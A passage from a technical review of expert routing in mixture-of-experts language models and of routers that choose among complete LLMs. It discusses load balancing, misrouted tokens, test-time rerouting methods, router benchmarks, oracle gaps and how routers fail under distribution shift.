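Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one expert per token, perfectly even routing gives a loss of 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If one expert receives every token and all of the probability, the loss is 4.

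*OLMoE* (2024) reports that the load-balancing loss improved the model's predictions after only a few billion tokens of training, but warns that forcing equal use of experts may keep them from specialising in particular domains. The size of this effect depends on which texts the training program uses to measure the balance. Many programs measure it within each micro-batch, the handful of texts that one processor handles at a time. If all of those texts are computer code, the loss pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts.

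Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, measured load balance over the whole batch rather than each micro-batch. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, increasing the number of texts over which balance was measured from 4 to 512 lowered perplexity from 8.17 to 8.04, and clear specialization in mathematics and code appeared among the experts. Measuring balance on a random sample from the whole batch, with no more tokens than a micro-batch, also gave a perplexity of 8.04, so the improvement came from the variety of the text rather than its amount. Some of the earlier failures to find subject specialists may therefore reflect how developers balanced the load.

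According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances expert load over the whole batch, while DeepSeek-V3 uses no balancing loss for this purpose. Instead, DeepSeek-V3 adds a bias to each expert's score, lowering it during training if the expert is overloaded and raising it if the expert is underused.

Experts that receive equal traffic can still differ in quality. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, point out that when a token is sent to a plausible but lower-ranked expert, that expert may have learned little about such tokens. Their training method prepares experts for these routing mistakes, rather than trying to prevent them, by giving extra weight to the experts with the highest losses. When they forced tokens to middle-ranked experts, the resulting increase in loss was 4.3% smaller than with standard training. In a model with 10.3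 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 66.3% to 67.7%.

### Comparing the chosen experts with 32 alternatives

To find out whether routers choose well, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, kept a model frozen and changed only which experts ran. Their main test used the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 100 hard problems from the mathematics collection MATH. It had four steps:

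1. The model solves a problem, and the researchers keep one solution with a correct final answer.
2. At each token of the solution, they take the 32 experts with the highest scores, add random noise to those scores and pick the top 8. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 alternative sets, or routes, that cost the same to run.
3. They run each route and record the probability that the model then gives to the next token of the correct solution.
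4. They group the tokens by the average probability under the 32 alternatives. Tokens above 90% are confident, those from 50% to 90% are ambiguous, and the rest are fragile.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Router's choice was among the best 10 | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% |
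| Probability of the next token, router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability of the next token, best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On confident tokens, the choice of route hardly matters because every route does well. On fragile tokens, the best route raised the probability of the next token by 20.4 percentage points, but the router almost never selected it. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router becomes uninformative on the tokens that determine whether hard reasoning succeeds.

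The pattern was similar in other layers and models. On fragile tokens, the gap between the router's choice and the best route was 11.4 points in the first layer of the same model and 12.8 in a middle one. In the last layers, it was 11.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 20.8 for OLMoE. OLMoE's router chose the best route more often than the others did, on 6.4% of fragile tokens.

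### How much of the gap a router could close

The researchers pick the best route after seeing which token comes next, so, as with any oracle, part of the gap can arise by chance. Suppose the token's probabilities under 33 routes scatter at random around 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest will average about 61%, close to the reported figure for fragile tokens. A gap of 20 points is therefore weak evidence that the router could have done better, although we can't conclude that the gap is all chance, because Yoon and colleagues do not report the actual spread.

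The 0.8% figure should also be compared with chance. If all 33 routes were interchangeable, each would be the best 3% of the time and among the best ten 30% of the time. On fragile tokens, the router's choice is the best less often than that but among the best ten slightly more often, as one would expect of a route in the middle of the group. The alternatives are random variations on the router's own scores, so some improve the prediction and others worsen it, with the original in between. A route in that position will rarely be the best of 33, even when it is the most sensible choice beforehand.

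Using the next token as the target also has a flaw. At a fragile point, several continuations may lead to a correct answer, but the recorded solution contains only one of them. If it contains "therefore", a route that makes "therefore" likelier than "so" gets a better score, although the reasoning is no better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the recorded token was a matter of luck.

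Fragile tokens occur throughout familiar text, wherever the continuation is hard to guess, and text from an unfamiliar source may contain many easy tokens, so fragility is not a measure of whether text comes from a new distribution. Yoon and colleagues found a similar gap of 21.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but they did not compare sources present in training with sources absent from it.

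### Why experts that do not run send no signal

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the gradient. Write L for the loss on one token. The chosen experts' weights respond to their scores as in the 1991 gate, so raising the score of a chosen expert j moves the layer's output towards that expert's output at the rate gⱼ(Eⱼ(x) − h). The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇ₕL · (Eⱼ(x) − h)

If expert j is outside the top k, its score sⱼ does not appear in the formula for h, so the derivative of h with respect to sⱼ is zero. The model also does not compute the expert's output, Eⱼ(x).

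Suppose the outputs are single numbers, the target is 12 and the loss is the squared error. The router runs experts A and B, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A outputs 10 and B outputs 20, so the blend is 14, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the blend, ∇ₕL, is 2 × (14 − 12) = 4. The derivative with respect to A's score is 0.6 × 4 × (10 − 14) = −9.6, and the derivative with respect to B's score is +9.6, so training shifts weight from B to A. Expert C would have output 12, but its score doesn't change because it did not run.

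Some models apply the softmax to all N experts and don't rescale the weights of the chosen ones. The scores of unused experts then get a gradient through the shared denominator, but that gradient still contains no information about what those experts would have produced. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes the missing part as a second term in the derivative, which captures how the set of chosen experts changes. Standard training drops this term by treating the set as fixed.

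The load-balancing loss can bring a neglected expert into use, but it can't indicate which tokens that expert would help with, because its gradient depends only on how often each expert runs and the probability the router assigns it.

The router can get some indirect evidence about an expert it did not select for a token if that expert runs on similar tokens, because a linear router applies what it learns from one token to others like it. This works best where the training data contain many similar tokens. On inputs from a new source, the router relies entirely on this generalization.

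One remedy is to run a few extra experts during training. *TradingMoE* (2026), a system for financial markets, samples them at random from the experts the router did not choose. If replacing the lowest-scoring chosen expert with a sampled one would reduce the loss, the update raises the sampled expert's score relative to the chosen expert's. If the sampling is uniform, the expected gradient equals the mean gradient over all unchosen experts.

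### Retraining a single router

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether a trained model could close some of the gap. They retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters, on about 2,200 correct solutions to MATH problems. For each token whose loss exceeded 0.1, they sampled alternative routes (32 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 16 for GPT-OSS-20B). If the best of these beat the current route, the update raised the probability of the experts that were only in the better route and lowered the probability of those only in the current one. The update gave more weight to larger improvements. At test time, the model used ordinary top-k routing.

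They tested both models on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 30 from another competition, HMMT, with 160 attempts per problem. They measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. The retrained models were slightly ahead at most values of K, and their 95% confidence intervals were separate from those of the original models over part of the range. The intervals account for chance variation between attempts but treat the 90 problems as fixed, so they don't show whether the result would hold on other problems. Yoon and colleagues call the shifts small and present them as a check that some improvement is possible, not as a way to improve models.

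The paper's measurements suggest that the retrained router recovered little of the apparent gap. On the same solutions, it chose the best route for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. But averaged over all tokens, the probability of the correct next token rose only from about 89.6% to 89.8%, while the best of 33 routes would have reached 93.6%. Most of the gap may be impossible to predict from the hidden state, or a linear router may be too simple to predict it.

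Ordinary fine-tuning can make routing worse. In *Routing by Analogy*, Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) retrained all the routers in three models with the usual loss, on labelled questions similar to the test questions. Overall accuracy fell in all three, from 43.3% to 40.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. The usual gradient provides no comparison between the chosen experts and the ones that did not run, though overfitting to small datasets may also have contributed.

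### Choosing experts matters more than weighting them

For each token, a router selects which experts run and sets the weight of each one's output. Chen and Yao separated selection from weighting in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by running eight experts per layer in every condition.

| How the eight experts are chosen and weighted | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Increase | Increase on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router's top eight, router's weights | 6.64 | | |
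| Router's top eight, equal weights | 9.95 | 49.7% | 20.3% |
| Sampled from the router's probabilities | 27.22 | 310% | 135% |
| Chosen uniformly at random | 117.39 | 1,667% | 623% |

Ignoring the router's weights did much less damage than ignoring its choice of experts. Chen and Yao found that sampling raised perplexity about six times as much as equal weights did, but perplexity exaggerates large losses. In log loss on Wikipedia, equal weights add 0.40 per token and sampling adds 1.41, a ratio of 3.5. The order was the same in Gemma-4-26B-A4B, where perplexity rose by 34%, 218% and 2,436%.

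Sampling does so badly because the router's probabilities are very flat. On average, the top expert out of 256 has a probability of 4.6%, and the top eight together have 18.2%. Eight draws from this distribution include fewer than two of the router's top eight on average. The small differences between scores still matter, as the result for random choice shows.

Yoon and colleagues found that many alternative routes do about as well as the router's own, but they tested much smaller changes. They changed one token in one layer at a time and drew only from the 32 highest-scoring experts, whereas Chen and Yao changed every token in all 40 layers and could draw any expert. Changing a single layer often does little harm. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), removing the five most heavily weighted of OLMoE's eight active experts at 500 token positions raised the average loss by 0.35 when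 done in the last layer and by at most 0.08 in each of the other five layers tested. Even with seven experts removed, the median increase stayed below 0.02 in every layer tested, so most of the damage fell on a minority of tokens.

The weights also set the strength of the experts' combined output. Dividing the top eight probabilities by their total of 0.182 multiplies them by about 5.5. If an engineer cuts the number of running experts from eight to four to save computation, the total shrinks and the remaining four get larger weights than they did in training. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, this lowered accuracy by 4.65 points. When Chen and Yao divided by the total for the top 16 experts instead, accuracy fell by only 0.35 points with the same four experts running. Most of the drop therefore came from overweighting the remaining experts rather than from losing the other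 four.

### Why equal weights work for separate models but not here

Separately trained forecasters and classifiers each produce a complete answer in the same units. If three forecasters predict 10, 12 and 14 hospital admissions, the average is a sensible forecast whichever of them is best. An expert inside a sparse model outputs a correction fitted during training to the router's weights and the other experts chosen with it, so changing the weights afterwards breaks that fit. A fair test of equal weighting would train the experts under equal weights from the start, as with the 1991 mixtures.

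The ablation also gave equal weights only to the eight experts that the router had already selected, and no condition weighted all 256 experts equally. Weighting the selected experts equally is like averaging a shortlist of good forecasts, except that the router selects a new shortlist for every token.

Estimation error explains much of the forecast combination puzzle, but it is also a smaller problem for a language model's routers, because they learn from billions of tokens.

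Both test collections, Wikipedia articles and Python code, are ordinary training material for language models, so the ablation doesn't show how the router's weights would compare with equal weights on a new source. That comparison matters because equal weights outperformed Honda and colleagues' learned gate mainly after a distribution shift.

### C3PO: borrowing routes from solved examples

Some methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and adjust the routing for each new question. *C3PO* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) uses a reference set of questions that the model has answered correctly. For each new question, it finds the three most similar reference questions, adjusts the routing weights to reduce the loss on their known answers, and applies the adjusted weights to the new question. To save computation, it changes only the last token's routing weights for the 20 highest-scoring experts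 in each of the last five layers.

Li and colleagues tested OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, science and what pronouns refer to. They compared C3PO with putting similar solved examples in the prompt, and with two methods that train a short prefix or prompt for the frozen model. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | OLMoE | DeepSeekMoE |
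|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 73.7% | 69.5% |
| Trained prompt | 72.2% | 68.8% |
| C3PO | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Routing optimised with the true answer | 85.2% | 80.8% |

With C3PO, OLMoE gained 7 to 15 percentage points on individual benchmarks, and DeepSeekMoE gained 6 to 11. Li and colleagues write that C3PO captures about 93% of the oracle's performance, but that figure includes the accuracy the unmodified model already had. C3PO closed 61% of the gap between the unmodified model and the oracle for OLMoE and 56% for DeepSeekMoE.

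Li and colleagues argue that routers choose especially badly on difficult or out-of-distribution inputs, but they did not measure the gains on such inputs separately. The reference questions did come from different datasets than the test questions, such as two other collections of science questions for the science benchmarks. This is a mild shift, because C3PO's reference set still contained thousands of solved questions of the same kind.

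Later tests found much smaller gains. Lyu and colleagues applied C3PO to a version of OLMoE and found that accuracy rose from 46.8% to 48.0% on MMLU, barely changed on medical exam questions, and fell from 27.3% to 24.2% on GPQA. They attribute the weak results to small reference sets, which shrink further because C3PO discards every question the model got wrong.

Their own method, kNN-MoE, keeps those questions. For each token in the reference answers, it stores the router's input and a set of scores adjusted to make the correct token more likely. At test time, it finds the most similar stored input and computes

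new scores = (1 − λ) × router's scores + λ × stored scores

where λ is the similarity, between 0 and 1. If nothing similar is in the store, λ is close to zero and the original router decides. This prevents a poor match from causing much harm, but it also means that the method offers no help on inputs unlike any reference example. Lyu and colleagues name severe distribution shift as a limitation for this reason.

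Overall accuracy rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points in each of three models. In OLMoE, the gains were largest on the third of questions with the highest perplexity. Accuracy on that third rose by about 6 points on GPQA and on two medical benchmarks, but by only 0.2 points on SuperGPQA, a larger set of graduate-level questions. Lyu and colleagues take high perplexity as a sign that an input is far from the router's training data, but a question can also have high perplexity because it is hard.

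### Rerouting without outside data

*Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the routing using only the text of the current conversation. In each layer, it adds one adjustable number, initially zero, to the router's score for each expert. Before answering, the method takes five gradient steps on these numbers to make the model better at predicting the words of the prompt. It repeats this after every 128 generated tokens, with the new text included. Like the domain posterior in DEMix, the method uses the text so far as evidence about which experts suit the rest.

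The tests covered three models and five benchmarks (two on programming, two on mathematics and one on general knowledge). C3PO received 100 reference examples for each benchmark. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Unmodified | Three examples in the prompt | C3PO | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 50.9% | 49.3% | 48.1% | 53.6% |
| OLMoE | 33.6% | 32.7% | 34.3% | 36.1% |
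| Qwen1.5-MoE | 41.8% | 42.7% | 39.8% | 43.7% |

C3PO did worse than the unmodified model in two of the three cases. The small reference sets may be one reason. Another may be that C3PO changes the routing at only one token, which may be enough to choose option A or B but not to write a program.

Rerouting raised average scores by 1.9 to 2.7 points, with the largest gains on the programming benchmark HumanEval. It also increased DeepSeek-V2-Lite's time per HumanEval problem from 10.7 to 20.1 seconds. The full method makes larger changes in layers where a measure of the router's confidence is high. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, changing all layers equally, changing only the last five, or changing a random selection left average accuracy slightly below that of the unmodified model.

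With rerouting, GPT-OSS-20B's majority vote over eight attempts was right on 83.3% of the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 76.7% without it. But the share of problems that at least one attempt solved fell from 90.0% to 86.7%. The test has 30 problems, so the differences are two problems and one problem, respectively. Su and colleagues interpret the pattern as more consistent reasoning rather than a wider range of solutions.

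They also tested a change of context by putting examples from unrelated fields, such as mathematics, before a programming task. Rerouting outperformed the unmodified DeepSeek-V2-Lite with both related and unrelated examples. But the programming task was no less familiar than before, so this tests whether irrelevant text misleads the method rather than whether it finds suitable experts for a new kind of input. A more direct test would use text from a source absent from pretraining. Researchers could look for such a source for OLMoE, because its training data are public.

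## Routers that choose between complete language models

A query-level router assigns each query to one expert, whereas sparse models choose experts separately for every token. This is hard assignment, and each expert is a complete language model, often from a different company. Routing queries this way can raise accuracy, and it can also save money because many queries don't need the most expensive model.

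Equal weighting has no exact counterpart here. Two essays cannot be meaningfully averaged, and a majority vote works only for short answers and requires running every model. The most important baseline is therefore the best single model.

### Predicting which model will be right

The router usually sees only the query. For each model m, it estimates p̂ₘ(q), the probability that m will answer query q correctly, and picks the model with the highest estimate. If cost matters, it can instead pick the model with the highest value of

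(1 − λ) p̂ₘ(q) − λ cₘ(q)

Here cₘ(q) is the cost of the answer, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight given to cost. Suppose a large model has an 80% chance of being right at a cost of 1, and a small model has a 70% chance at a cost of 0.1. At λ = 0 the router picks the large model. It switches to the small model when λ rises above 0.1. At λ = 0.2, for example, the large model scores 0.44 and the small model scores 0.54.

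A nearest-neighbour router needs almost no training:

1. Run every model on a set of training queries and record which answers are correct.
2. Use a text encoder to turn each training query into an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
3. Embed the new query and find the k training queries closest to it.
4. For each model, use the share of those k queries that it answered correctly as the estimate.

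Suppose model A answered 70 of the 100 nearest queries correctly and model B answered 62. The router picks A, but if the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is almost 7 percentage points, so B could easily be better. With 750 neighbours the standard error falls to 2.4 points, but many of those neighbours have less in common with the query, so the router is mostly comparing how good the models are on a broad type of question.

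A trained classifier starts from the same records and embeddings:

1. Feed each embedding into a small neural network with one output per model.
2. Turn each output into a probability that this model's answer is correct.
3. Adjust the network to raise the probabilities for correct answers and lower them for incorrect ones.
4. For a new query, compute all the probabilities in one pass and pick the highest.

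Several models can be right about the same query, so the outputs need not sum to one. Shihab and colleagues warn against training on a single "best model" label per query, because the label is arbitrary in those cases.

### Twenty-one methods, nearly the same accuracy

*The Routing Plateau* compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using six text encoders and the same data splits for every method. One benchmark, Nine-by-30k, is the researchers' own collection of about 31,000 queries from 57 datasets, each answered by nine models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the encoders, ignoring cost. The last two columns are in percentage points.

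| Benchmark | Models | Nearest neighbours | Best method | Spread of the top five | Best method's gap to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 | 11.3 |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.36% | 68.38% | 0.07 | 14.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.16% | 67.51% | 0.52 | 30.5 |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.08% | 82.12% | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| SPROUT | 13 | 86.78% | 86.85% | 0.21 | 11.1 |

On average, the top five methods differed by 0.22 points, and the researchers found no significant difference between any of the pairs they could test. Nearest neighbours was never more than 0.35 points behind the best method. The best combinations of method and encoder were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The methods also performed similarly when their scores included a penalty for cost.

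Routing can gain very little over the best single model. On RouterBench, two of the weaker methods score exactly 80.27% with three or four different encoders, as they would if they sent every query to the same model. The best method scores only 0.12 points higher.

To test whether the routers needed more training, the researchers expanded the Nine-by-30k training set from 23,027 queries to 302,371 and retrained eight routers. More data alone raised average accuracy by 0.47 points, fine-tuning the encoder alone by 0.42, and a larger encoder alone by 0.13. All three together raised it by 1.24 points, which left the routers 13.3 points below the oracle on average. The nearest-neighbour router, with the extra data and larger encoder but no fine-tuning, reached 69.38%, the same as the average of the eight fine-tuned routers.

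### What the routers have learned

The researchers conclude that the routers mainly learn which models are strong overall, and little about individual queries. Their best evidence comes from hard queries, defined on Nine-by-30k as those that at most three of the nine models answer correctly. These make up 14% of the benchmark but account for 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. The nearest-neighbours router picks a correct model on 34.0% of them. Random choice would succeed on at most a third, so the router barely uses the query. The routers choose the strongest overall model about as often on hard queries as on the rest, even though a wider range of models gets the hard ones right.

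On SPROUT, some pairs of routers chose different models on as many as 70% of queries, but the median difference in accuracy between two routers was only 0.27 points. In many of the cases where two routers disagreed, both models answered correctly or both answered incorrectly. Where only one model was correct, each router had chosen it about equally often.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, explain why such different methods perform so similarly. RouterBench and SPROUT combine several older benchmarks, such as school mathematics problems and exam questions. With a common text encoder, 95.5% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours come from the same older benchmark on RouterBench, and 97.3% on SPROUT. A nearest-neighbour router therefore works much like a table that lists the best model for each benchmark. Torti and colleagues tested such a table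 directly, looking up each query's known source and sometimes its subject, and found it competitive with far more elaborate routers.

Describing the query in more detail improves routing slightly. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) uses a separate model to answer 16 questions about each query, such as how much reasoning or outside knowledge it needs. A small learner takes the answers, expressed as 40 probabilities, and predicts how well each of 20 language models will do. The router's accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 69.2% for the best single model. Four leading routers scored between 70.3% and 71.9% with the same pool of models, although on different splits of the data.

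### How much of the oracle gap is real

Language models' answers vary from run to run, so part of an oracle gap may be due to luck. *The Routing Plateau* tests this on Nine-by-30k. The researchers collected ten answers from each model to each of 5,000 test queries and counted a model as correct on a query if most of its answers were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so its gap to the best router shrank from 14.3 points to 13.3. Both gaps, however, use the router's accuracy on single answers. That accuracy might also change under majority grading, making the gap larger or smaller than 13.3 points.

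Luck mattered more in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, which tested five vision-language models that differed only in their random seeds. Each model attempted each of 240 geometry problems 16 times, and a problem counted as covered if the model solved it in at least 10% of its attempts. An oracle that picked the most successful model for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best single model.

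To measure how much of that was luck, the researchers pooled the 80 results for each problem and randomly split them into five groups of 16. This removes any real difference between the models, but it still produced the same average gap of 9.6 points. They also used half of each model's attempts to pick a model for each problem and the other half to score the choice, and the gap fell to 2.0 points. These tests can miss small advantages, since in simulations they detected a true gap of about 5 points only half the time.

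Equal weighting did not help this pool either. A majority vote over nine answers drawn from all five models covered 1.1 points more than a vote over nine answers from the best one, but the uncertainty interval included zero. On a second dataset, the mixed vote covered 1.5 points less. Both differences are averages over a range of success thresholds.

The two papers can both be right about their own models. The nine models in the first differ in size, developer and training data, so there are more real differences in their strengths. The second paper shows how training can create such differences. After light training on two different datasets, the gap stayed close to what random dealing produced. After longer training on more problems, each model did better than the other on its own dataset, and the gap was 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 from random dealing.

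Grading can also distort the gap. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, graded four sizes of Gemma 4 both by using another language model as a judge and by checking whether the chosen letter on a multiple-choice question matched the answer key.

| Gain from the smallest model to the largest | Graded by a judge model | Graded by the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 15.9 points | 28.9 points |
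| MedQA medical questions | 50.7 points | 40.4 points |

The judge marked down many MMLU answers that had the correct letter, and on medical questions it gave the larger models credit for some fluent but wrong answers. Length limits also cut off 65% of the MMLU answers and 57% of the MedQA answers. A router trained on the judge's grades would underestimate the value of a large model on MMLU and overestimate it on MedQA.

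### Complementary answers that a router cannot predict

A router may be unable to close the oracle gap even when the gap is real. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, B answers 50, and at least one of them is right on 85, so the oracle gap is 25 points. If A is right on the mathematics questions and B on the history questions, a router can learn the rule and score close to 85. If the router can't find anything in the questions that separates A's successes from B's, it can do no better than send everything to A and score 60.

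Shihab and colleagues prove that the best possible router has an accuracy equal to the average of

maxₘ P(model m is correct | what the router sees)

The oracle's accuracy is the probability that at least one model is correct. A router can match it only if the router's information always identifies a correct model when there is one. But a particular router's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a better method might extract it from the same query.

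Shihab and colleagues' experiments with eight small models support both parts of this distinction. Even with the wider intervals described earlier, they found an oracle gap above zero on all four benchmarks, with the lower ends of the 95% intervals ranging from 1.6 to 18.1 points. They then considered eleven policies, of which three were trained routers and eight always used the same model. On every benchmark, the interval for the best policy's gain over the best single model started at zero. The models' answers therefore complemented each other, but the data were not enough to confirm that any of these routers benefited.

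A router's choice matters only on queries where some models succeed and others fail. If those queries make up a share D of all queries and the oracle gap is L, the router beats the best single model only if its error rate on them is below L/D. In the geometry experiment, L was 0.113 and D was 0.233, so the error rate had to be below 48.2%. Three text-based routers had error rates of 51.8%, 50.0% and 41.1%. The third gained 1.7 points in coverage, but the interval for that gain included zero.

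Sending each problem to the model trained on its dataset did not solve this. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* includes a router that always does so, using the pool with longer training. At the 10% threshold, it covered 0.9 points less than the best single model, because the model trained on geometry was stronger overall and met this low threshold more often on both datasets. At the 70% threshold, where the other model led on its own dataset, the router covered 1.9 points more than the best single model, with an interval from 0 to 4.0.

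Ordinary text embeddings lack some useful information about a query. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) pass the query through an open-weight language model and record its hidden states before it writes any answer. Their classifier, SharedTrunkNet, uses these hidden states to predict whether each candidate model will be right, even when the candidates are closed commercial models. The table compares SharedTrunkNet with routers that use text features, on three pools of models and randomly split data. Gains are in percentage points over the best single model.

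| Pool | Best single model | Oracle | Nearest neighbours | Best text-based router | SharedTrunkNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | 89.3% | +5.8 | +8.3 | +10.9 |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 92.0% | +2.5 | +2.8 | +4.2 |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 89.4% | −1.9 | +1.1 | +1.2 |

With the large models, SharedTrunkNet closed 46% of the oracle gap, and using the extra model to read the query added less than 1% to the cost. The test set had only about 1,450 queries, so differences of one or two points between routers could be due to chance. In the mixed pool there was much less to gain from routing, since every model answered the same 52.5% of the questions correctly.

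### What a random test split hides

All the comparisons of routers so far split the data at random, so the test queries came from the same benchmarks as the training queries. Suppose model A is right on 80% of mathematics questions and 60% of law questions, while model B is right on 60% and 80%. A router that distinguishes the two subjects scores 80% on a random split, compared with 70% for either model alone. If it then receives medical questions worded like the law questions, it sends them to B, which is right on 60% of them, although A is right on 80%. A random split of the mathematics and law questions could not have revealed this failure, because it contains no medical questions.

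Repeated questions are another problem, because if the same question appears in both training and test data, a nearest-neighbour router can look up which models got it right. Perifanis and colleagues prevented this by keeping identical queries on the same side of every split, but the training data still contained other questions from the same benchmark.

Torti and colleagues held out each of the older benchmarks in RouterBench and SPROUT in turn and trained the routers on the rest. When a query's own benchmark was missing from the training data, a single other benchmark supplied most of the query's neighbours (78% on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT). That benchmark resembled the query in topic or format, but its results were rarely the best predictor of which model to use.

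They measured success by utility, which is the answer's score minus a charge for its cost, averaged over 13 settings of the charge. They tried each routing rule with text embeddings and with hidden states from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model.

| Routing rule | RouterBench, text | RouterBench, hidden states | SPROUT, text | SPROUT, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
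| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.662 | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.773 |
| Ridge regression | 0.680 | 0.690 | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| Neural network | 0.676 | 0.692 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Avengers-Pro (clustering) | 0.666 | 0.658 | 0.744 | 0.771 |
| Family Adaptation | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.760 | 0.777 |

With text embeddings, nearest neighbours lost its advantage and did no better than the best single model. The other text-based rules beat the best single model on RouterBench, but on SPROUT only ridge regression and Family Adaptation did. Replacing the embeddings with hidden states improved nearly every rule. Torti and colleagues chose which layer's hidden states to use after exploring RouterBench, so the SPROUT results are less likely to be biased by that choice. Because utility includes cost, a router can score higher by choosing cheaper models even if they answer fewer questions correctly.

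Family Adaptation is Torti and colleagues' own rule, and it resembles the domain classifiers that Mancini and colleagues used for images. A classifier assigns each training benchmark a probability based on how much the new query resembles it, and the router uses these probabilities to weight the models' past results. Suppose a query gets a weight of 0.7 for mathematics and 0.3 for law. If model A's average utility is 0.8 on mathematics and 0.5 on law, its estimate is 0.71. If model B's averages are 0.6 and 0.7, its estimate is 0.63, so the router picks A. The router makes a hard choice of one model, but its estimates combine results from several benchmarks, so a misleading neighbour has less influence.

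The router's input mattered more than its complexity. When Torti and colleagues used the same small language model to encode SharedTrunkNet's inputs, it scored 0.695 on RouterBench and 0.783 on SPROUT. Nearest neighbours using hidden states scored slightly higher on RouterBench and slightly lower on SPROUT.

### A fall from 78.7% to 39.2%

Garg and Sagtani report one of the largest drops in a router's accuracy. They trained routers on 12,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset to choose among four Gemma models. The correct label for each instruction was the smallest model that earned full marks from the judge. Accuracy at predicting this label was 78.7% on other Alpaca instructions and 39.2% on the medical questions in MedQA.

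A change in the mix of labels explains almost all of this fall. The smallest model was the correct label for 79.3% of the Alpaca test instructions, and the routers had learned to choose it nearly every time. On MedQA, the smallest model earned full marks on 38.1% of questions, and for 3.0% of questions no model earned full marks. The smallest model was therefore the correct label for 38.1/97.0, or 39.3%, of the questions that at least one model could solve. A router that always chose it would score 39.3%, almost equal to the reported 39.2%. The same calculation for MMLU gives 53.3%, close to the reported 54.1%.

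The routers also learned nothing about the queries, so there was nothing that could fail to transfer. A router trained on random numbers instead of query features also scored 79.3% on Alpaca. Giving rare labels more weight in training makes the router choose all four models, which Garg and Sagtani take as a sign that the task is learnable. But this router recognised only 31% of each label's cases on average, compared with 25% for guessing among the four labels.

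The routing still did practical damage, because the smallest model got only 42.9% of the medical questions right according to the answer key, while the largest got 83.3%. A router that has learned to save money on easy instructions can keep choosing the cheap model when the questions become difficult.

### Smaller losses between related subjects

Routers lost much less accuracy when Varshney and colleagues trained them on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) questions from the exam collection MMLU-Pro and tested them on its humanities and social science questions. In a harder test, they excluded Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, from the training data and then tested the routers on it. Both tests used the mixed pool of nine models. The table compares each router's accuracy with that of the same router trained on all subjects.

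| Router | Humanities, trained on STEM | Humanities, trained on all | Last Exam, held out | Last Exam, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedTrunkNet | 88.2% | 88.9% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| Separate classifier per model | 86.5% | 86.9% | 12.8% | 39.0% |
| One classifier for all models | 87.2% | 88.5% | 30.9% | 42.9% |
| Matrix factorisation | 81.9% | 86.0% | 19.0% | 41.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.4% | 85.8% | 23.4% | 29.8% |
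| GraphRouter | 85.6% | 91.3% | 32.9% | 50.0% |

On the humanities questions, the losses ranged from 0.4 to 5.7 points. Varshney and colleagues describe SharedTrunkNet's loss of 0.7 points as the smallest, but nearest neighbours and the separate classifiers each lost only 0.4. Small losses would be expected if the routers rely mostly on which model is strongest overall, since that ranking may be much the same in both groups of subjects. The choice of model also doesn't affect the score on questions that every model gets right.

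The humanities losses may be overstated. Varshney and colleagues normally set aside 15% of their 14,469 questions for testing, or about 2,170, but the humanities test has 3,503. Unless they used a different split here, at least 1,300 of the test questions were also in the training data for the routers trained on all subjects. This overlap would raise those routers' scores and make the loss from switching subjects look larger than it is.

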